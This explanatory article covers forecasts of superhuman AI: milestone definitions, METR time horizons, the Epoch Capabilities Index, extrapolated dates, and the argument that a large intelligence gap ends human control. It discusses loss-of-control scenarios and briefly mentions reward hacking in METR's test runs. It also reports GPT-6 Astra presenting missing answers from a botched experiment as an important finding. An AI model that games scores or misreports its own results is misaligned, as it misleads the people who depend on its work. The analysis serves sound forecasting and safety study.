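# Forecasts of superhuman AI and the argument that a gap in intelligence ends human control

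## What the forecasts are about and why they matter for control

Forecasts of superhuman AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will outperform the best humans, either at a specific task or at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers produce them mainly by measuring how fast AI systems have improved and extending the trend. Many people who take these forecasts seriously also believe that humans could not keep control of an AI much more intelligent than themselves. Together, the two claims imply that people may lose control of AI at roughly the time it far surpasses them.

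### Models, compute, benchmarks and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, debug a program or operate a computer. Developers don't write rules for these tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how they train the model instead. They run huge amounts of data through layers of connected units, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. A trained model is a very long list of these weights. Engineers can learn little about what the model can do by reading them, so developers find out by trying it.

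Training compute is the number of calculations that go into this process. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional account of the next few years, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as much. Forecasters like training compute because they can count it and companies have to buy the chips well in advance. But it leaves a good deal out, since improvements from early 2025 onward have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

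A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers compare models by their scores on the same benchmark, and most trends in AI capability are trends in these scores. But good results on tests before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because real work is messier than the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Abilities are also "jagged", meaning that a system can answer graduate-level science questions but fail at tasks a clerk would find trivial.

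An AI agent is a system that acts as well as answers. Given a goal, it might run code, open web pages and send messages for hours with little supervision. The term has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal to treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (roughly, staying on course over time). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a simpler contrast that is more useful for the question of control, which is that agents directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. When a model only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it, whereas an agent acts without that person or at least with less involvement from them.

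### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads their probability over all the dates when an event could happen, and the possibility that it never will, rather than giving a single date. The median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread shows how unsure they are, and forecasters often report it as the dates by which they think the event is 10% and 90% likely to have happened.

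Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Reporting only the 2032 median would leave out most of this forecast, because the 10% date is five years earlier and the 90% date is more than fifty years later. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is typical, since the event cannot happen before today and many things could delay it. The paper mentions limits on chip production, investment and energy.

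The lopsided shape also explains why the most likely year, the mode, can fall before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving next year, 20% the year after, 15% in the third year and 10% in the fourth, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the following decades. The second year is the most likely, but the cumulative probability is only 30% by the end of that year and doesn't pass 50% until the fourth. The same forecast could therefore be summarized as "most likely in year two" or "even odds by year four."

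*AI 2027* caused this confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues set their story in 2027 because that was their modal year when they published it in April 2025; their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported a delay. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, these were two different statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a real delay of two to three years, but the switch from mode to median made it look longer.

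### The milestones

A forecast also needs an event, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar candidate, is a poor one because its definition is vague. It means roughly an AI that can do almost everything a human can, and people interpret "almost" differently. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect them to be close because an occupation is made up of tasks.

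Other popular terms have similar problems. "Transformative AI" means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, so the term describes AI's effect on history as much as the AI itself. The AI company Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI", a phrase that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define precisely before anyone could check the prediction.

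The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the term AGI with a series of narrower milestones, four of which matter here.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company need only have this preference. It need not actually dismiss anyone, and the AI need not beat every engineer at every part of the job. For modelling, the group uses a stricter definition, which requires that the AI, if placed in a present-day company and run on 5% of its computing power, would alone produce as much as the human coders would without any AI.

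*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding ability, an SAR has "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. It is superhuman at one occupation, AI research, and gets so much attention because it can help build its successors.

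Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or surpasses the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. In the working test, a system given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them at the same time using half of the country's AI computing power. Because the test covers only remote jobs, a system could pass without being able to do physical work.

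Superintelligence is AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters define "much" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. This definition assumes a scale on which a gap in skill can be doubled. Chess has something like such a scale, but it is hard to say what doubling the gap would mean in diplomacy.

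Not everyone follows these definitions. The AI Futures Project itself used "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its April 2026 update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts even an SAR as a form of superintelligence, so a date in that essay may differ from one given by the AI Futures Project even if both expect the same events at the same times.

In practice, the distinction between being superhuman at one task and being superhuman in general causes the most trouble. An AI that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove is superhuman at proving that theorem, and perhaps at a whole class of such problems, but it may not be able to run a laboratory or negotiate a contract. Proofs can be checked, and AI seems to be furthest ahead on work that can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares AI's time horizon on easily verified software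 tasks with its time horizon on the more general test suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes half the time. It was around 20 times longer on the easily verified tasks than on METR's suite, where the author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, it was two or three times *shorter* than on METR's suite. The same models can therefore appear far above human level or well below it, depending on which tasks the tester picks.

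### Time until what?

Even when a forecast's milestone is precisely defined, there are three different dates to distinguish. One is when somebody has a system with the capability. Another is when the system changes the world outside the company that built it. The third is what Mowshowitz calls the Point of No Return, after which human decisions make no practical difference to how things turn out.

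The three can happen years apart, and in more than one order. A TED-AI could exist while most offices carried on as before, because firms would still have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. The Point of No Return might pass before much had visibly changed, if a system inside one company were already beyond anyone's power to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Mowshowitz thinks the ability to change course would more likely fade gradually than end in a single dramatic moment, which would make the date hard to recognise even for people living through it.

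Forecasters themselves sometimes combine dates for different events. The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018 includes a 2020 statement giving a 50% chance that the *point of no return* would come by 2030, and a 2023 estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Putting both on one graph does little harm for readers who expect these events to happen close together, but treating them as one series is misleading for readers who expect ten years between capability and irreversible change.

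### The two steps

With the terms in place, the whole case is short:

1. **The forecast.** By about a certain date, AI will far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. **The control claim.** People cannot control an AI that far exceeds them at virtually all cognitive tasks.

If both are true, then by about that date there will be AI that people cannot control. "Control" here means the continuing ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not it chooses to comply. People do not control an AI that does what they want only because it is well disposed towards them. The conclusion is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, since an uncontrolled AI might still be benevolent.

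The forecast of superhuman AI could be true even if the claim that a gap in intelligence ends human control is false. Trends in benchmark scores measure how well AI does tasks, not whether an operator could still shut the system down. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a grim ending and a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. The hopeful ending isn't evidence that such an outcome is attainable, but it does show that these forecasters see no contradiction between superhuman AI and a good outcome. One of them, answering a reader's question under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saw "a decent shot" at getting an honest AI researcher of roughly human level, which would then, with luck, solve the remaining problems of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) in time. This is a hope that very capable AI will deserve trust,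 and someone could share it and still accept the control claim.

The control claim is that people cannot control an AI if it far exceeds them, so it can also be true when the forecast is false. In the same exchange, a reader attributed a conditional claim of this kind to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned about superintelligence, and the forecaster accepted that the forecasting group's own view was less pessimistic. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2116, or never, can fully agree with MIRI's claim. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 in January 2026, and none of those revisions gave a reason to think the eventual system would be easier or harder to control.

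The forecast date determines how much time people have to prepare. If they needed fifteen years of research to learn how to keep such a system in check, or how to build one they could safely trust, its arrival in thirty years would be a manageable problem, but its arrival in three would be an emergency. Lifland and colleagues reason this way. They now expect an SAR in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align one, so they conclude that the industry should pause or at least slow down. Their conclusion depends on both the early date and the judgement that companies are unprepared.

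If people cannot control superintelligence yet, more years before it arrives may give them time to find the missing methods. A stronger claim is that they could never control it, however long they worked at it. In that case, extra years would be useful only for making the AI trustworthy or for agreeing not to build it.

No one has to settle the date before acting. In December 2025, Lifland forecast full coding automation with a median date of 2032 and a 10% chance by mid-2027. Most people would insure a house against a smaller risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because measures taken too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave a society exposed. Mowshowitz concludes from the range of possible dates that it is a bad plan to assume there is plenty of time, or to stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if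 the decisive events come later.

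## How AI capability is measured on a scale that runs past human level

Forecasters who extend a trend need a measure that can keep rising, but a score on a single benchmark stops at 100%. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a better model gets about the same score, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. On very hard benchmarks, every weak model scores close to zero. Two scales avoid both problems. METR expresses a model's capability as an amount of human working time, called the time horizon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Neither scale has an upper limit, so in principle both can measure AI that surpasses the best humans.

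### The time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which gives less weight to a very slow worker than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

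METR then gives a model the same tasks, along with tools such as a way to run code. The model attempts each task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in total. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped between 0% and 100%, and it relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, *t*. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight. In symbols:

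chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. The number *b* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with *h* at 120 minutes and *b* at 0.6 has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

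A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's workers, who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

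### One index from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require anyone to time people. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope *a*, which differs between benchmarks, determines how much an advantage in ability adds to the score. In their results, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17% and GPT-5 would score 93%.

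Nobody can observe C or D directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them share some benchmarks with each, and these overlaps put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never played each other.

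The scale has no natural zero and no point that marks human level. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to zero. The ECI uses the same approach with newer data and different numbering. An ECI score of 174 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, and any resemblance to an IQ is accidental.

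To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched them with METR's measurements and found a formula:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours, close to METR's own figure for GPT-5. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). GPQA Diamond, a single benchmark of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

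Since ability is in the exponent, steady growth in the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months. The exponent also magnifies errors. An error of 0.2 units, roughly the spread among the ten best models at the time, changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two.

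The method reduces ability to a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A new benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when almost every model fails it, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

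### The figures for November 2026

In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the suite. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year.

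Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had earlier estimated the trend at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later.

Models performed less impressively on METR's open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from a signal of success, works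 best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a research direction.

The models have still improved at judgement. Faisal reports that METR graded Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has few tasks of this kind, and a change in verbal grade isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

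### How far to trust a time horizon

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. In March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that the interval was wide because the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving five it never solved. The top of the interval is about twelve times the bottom, which amounts to about 13 months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The interval is therefore wide enough to include a typical leading model from about four months earlier and one from almost nine months later. Since May, METR's page has warned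 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November suite relies more heavily on estimates, which make up most of its human times. Timing a week-long task is expensive because METR would have to pay several specialists to do it.

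Errors in METR's estimates of human task times distort the trend only if they grow or shrink with the length of the task. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the doubling time is unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. A systematic error as large as the differences in how fast people work would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers, which would make the times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

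The choice of statistical model has also begun to matter more. A correction METR (2026) discussed in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the assumption held fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth on METR's chart may reflect models moving through this 2-to-30-minute range.

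The upward trend is real despite these problems, but they mean that a twofold difference between two leading models is well within the error, and that "about a working week" is a rough description of GPT-6 Astra's capability.

### A horizon longer than a career

A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, only eleven doublings of a 40-hour week. How soon a model could reach a time horizon that long depends on how one extends the trend. It is hard to say what such a horizon would mean, because METR couldn't time anyone on tasks that take a whole career.

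Cotra thinks that the concept may start to stop being meaningful much earlier, at a few weeks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But they can split a month-long software project, with one person building the checkout page of a shop while another builds the inventory system. Projects that take years of labour almost always divide into smaller pieces, and Cotra describes many of them as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". METR's rules already exclude the extreme case by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

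If nearly all long projects divide in this way, a career-length horizon would describe almost no real tasks. It would also hardly matter, because a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could already take on projects of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is hard. Splitting a six-month project so well that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team needs, which would at least give very long projects a meaningful human completion time.

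Human time is also a poor measure for tasks that can't be divided, such as proving a hard conjecture. Many mathematicians would never find the proof however long they worked, so the problem has no typical human time. METR's method uses the times of people who succeeded, so it gives no time for a task that no person can do. Yet doing such tasks is much of what people mean by superhuman AI. Measures that don't use human times, such as the ECI or perplexity (how well a model predicts text), can still rank models in this range, but they can't express the models' lead in units of human work.

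### The same models on real work

The gap between test results and practical usefulness also affects METR's main suite of self-contained software tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argued that the gap is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with the lengths of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for a matching model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimated that the frontier stood at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Faisal gives an adjusted figure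 of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer than the larger pair, because that pair compares the companies' models with the best available anywhere. But the 33 and 41 depend on converting ECI scores to time horizons, and small errors in the score become large errors in hours. The gap is also far larger than the factor of two or three that Redwood Research found for everyday work at AI companies, though at 50% reliability.

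OpenAI's own publications support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", examined where its agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

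The two reports are compatible, because a system can complete some several-day tasks and still fail at many short ones. The 46% also suggests that OpenAI's 50% horizon on real research is between two and three hours. If its agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, that is less than a tenth of the working week on METR's suite. This gap would be large, but much smaller than Naam's headline ratios.

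Much of the difference comes from the choice of 80%. OpenAI's horizon apparently drops from a few hours at 50% to around a quarter of an hour at 80%, a steeper drop than in the imaginary model above. This would happen if many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Suppose 15% of the requests that staff make are impossible for an agent, perhaps because it lacks access to some system. It must then succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and only very short tasks will be easy enough. Naam discusses this "impossible tasks" objection, among others, in an addendum. It weakens the inference that a model with a nine-minute horizon can only do nine minutes of work, but anyone who wants to hand over a job must still deal with the failures, whatever their cause.

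In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

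Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Most of the failures they describe are failures of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who checked only that the experiment's code worked could have missed the mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

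The ECI is a poor guide to this kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models. None of them met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Does messy work follow the same trend?

Defenders of the benchmark trend can accept all of this and reply that AI performance on messy work lags behind but improves at a similar rate. If the time horizon on METR's suite is 33 times the horizon on messy work, and both double every 3.6 months, the lag is constant at about five doublings, or 18 months. A forecaster could add those 18 months to the predicted date.

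METR has some evidence for this. When it measured time horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Epoch's results are at least consistent with steady improvement. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. OpenAI's September report describes agents that take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often.

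But that reply works only if the *rates* are similar, and the most direct evidence suggests they are not. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have under either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario. If the time horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on the benchmark, the lag grows every month, and adding a fixed delay to a forecast would make the date too early.

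The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. So the data show that AI is getting better at messy work, but not that it is improving as fast as it does on the benchmark. Repeated measurements on a fixed set of real tasks would be more informative, but most of the relevant records are inside the companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has published less than OpenAI. When METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative.

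## How a trend becomes a date

A forecaster who accepts the time horizon as a measure, whatever its faults, still has to choose a starting value, a growth rate, the shape of the curve and the level that counts as superhuman to get a date from it. METR's measurements help with the starting value and the growth rate, but much less with the shape and the level, where forecasters disagree most.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, one formula combines the choices:

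t = d × log₂(H* / H₀)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, H* is the horizon the forecaster is waiting for, *d* is the doubling time and *t* is the length of the wait. The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three doublings, so if each takes four months, the wait is a year.

### A worked example

The figures below illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. They start from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or about 7.4 doublings away. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, those doublings would take 27 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would take 52 months.

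| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 working year | 3.6 months | 27 months | May 2028 |
| 12 hours | 1 working year | 7 months | 52 months | June 2030 |
| 12 hours | 10 working years | 3.6 months | 39 months | May 2029 |
| 12 hours | 10 working years | 7 months | 75 months | May 2032 |
| 5.3 hours | 1 working year | 3.6 months | 31 months | September 2028 |
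| 66 hours | 1 working year | 3.6 months | 18 months | August 2027 |

The doubling time affects the date most because it multiplies the whole wait, whereas an error in the start or the target only adds or removes a few doublings. The last two rows use the ends of METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, yet their dates are only 13 months apart. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. At 3.6 months per doubling, that difference moves the date by about six weeks.

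This advice works as long as someone can still measure the starting value. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of evidence Anthropic had shared. But a forecaster who takes the starting value from the trend can't use that value to check the trend.

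The latest measured horizon is about 40 hours, for the best models of November 2026. Reaching a working year from there would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate and 40 at the slow one. That gives July 2028 and March 2030, close to the dates in the table. If the horizon had grown at the fast rate from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed its tasks in between and both estimates are rough.

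The figures above are for 50% reliability. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, so a forecaster who requires a horizon of one working year at 80% reliability adds 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the fast rate.

### How long the fast pace can last

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a reason to expect the slower rate to return. Since 2024, AI companies have rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of their computing. Once it takes up a large share, they will have to buy far more chips to multiply it again. The essay's best guess was that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave much the same reason for expecting a slowdown.

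METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. If the slowdown began at the end of 2026, the 27-month wait in the table's first row would become 42 months, and the date would be August 2029. The earlier fast growth would still matter, because two years of 3.5-month doublings leave the horizon about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's data begin in 2019, which would justify extending the general upward trend into the early 2030s. The faster pace began only in 2024, so by the same rule it might last until about 2029.

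### Curves that bend upward

Under steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Growth is superexponential if it is faster than that, and in the version these forecasters use, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took. Call that fraction *r*. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

t = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As *n* grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds d / (1 − r). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *r* is 0.9, the next three take 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months. Any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the curve passes any given length, such as a working year or a career, within that time.

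An AI could have an infinite time horizon without being able to do everything, because METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it. To have an infinite 80% horizon, an AI would only need to succeed at 80% of the tasks people can do, however long those tasks are. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes METR's researchers making this point in their original paper. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, the trend must at some point have become faster than exponential.

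I find no gap in that inference, but it establishes very little about dates.

The curve could stay exponential until shortly before such an AI appeared, and then jump. An AI might also be better than people at nearly everything and still succeed less than 80% of the time on extremely long tasks, so its horizon would be very long but finite. The forecasters consider this less likely.

They give another argument for an early, gradual bend. Moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks would depend almost entirely on planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once. Lifland's intuition, from personal coding experience, is that this effect becomes substantial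 for tasks that take somewhere between weeks and months.

Lifland also estimated *r*, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. He got about 0.93 by comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. So the curve with a constant *r* of 0.9 probably bends too early and then not sharply enough, though these estimates are one person's guesses.

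The measurements so far don't settle the matter. In the data Fithian analysed, doublings were not yet getting easier above half an hour. But METR had almost no tasks in the range of weeks to months, where Lifland expects them to get easier.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

This choice of shape had a large effect on the results of *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), which estimated in April 2025 when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". This standard is more demanding than the Automated Coder. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

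The simpler of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's two methods extended METR's trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the seven months of the long-run trend and the 3.5 months of the most recent data. Lifland put a 45% chance on superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 45% on steady exponential growth, and 10% on growth that slows down. They then ran simulations that drew most of the uncertain quantities at random from a range, and used the spread of the resulting dates as the forecast.

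Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long a time horizon would be enough. Jurkovic thought about a month and a half would do. Lifland thought an AI that could do six months of real work could probably automate large coding projects, but raised the requirement to ten years on METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and were timed on newcomers. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

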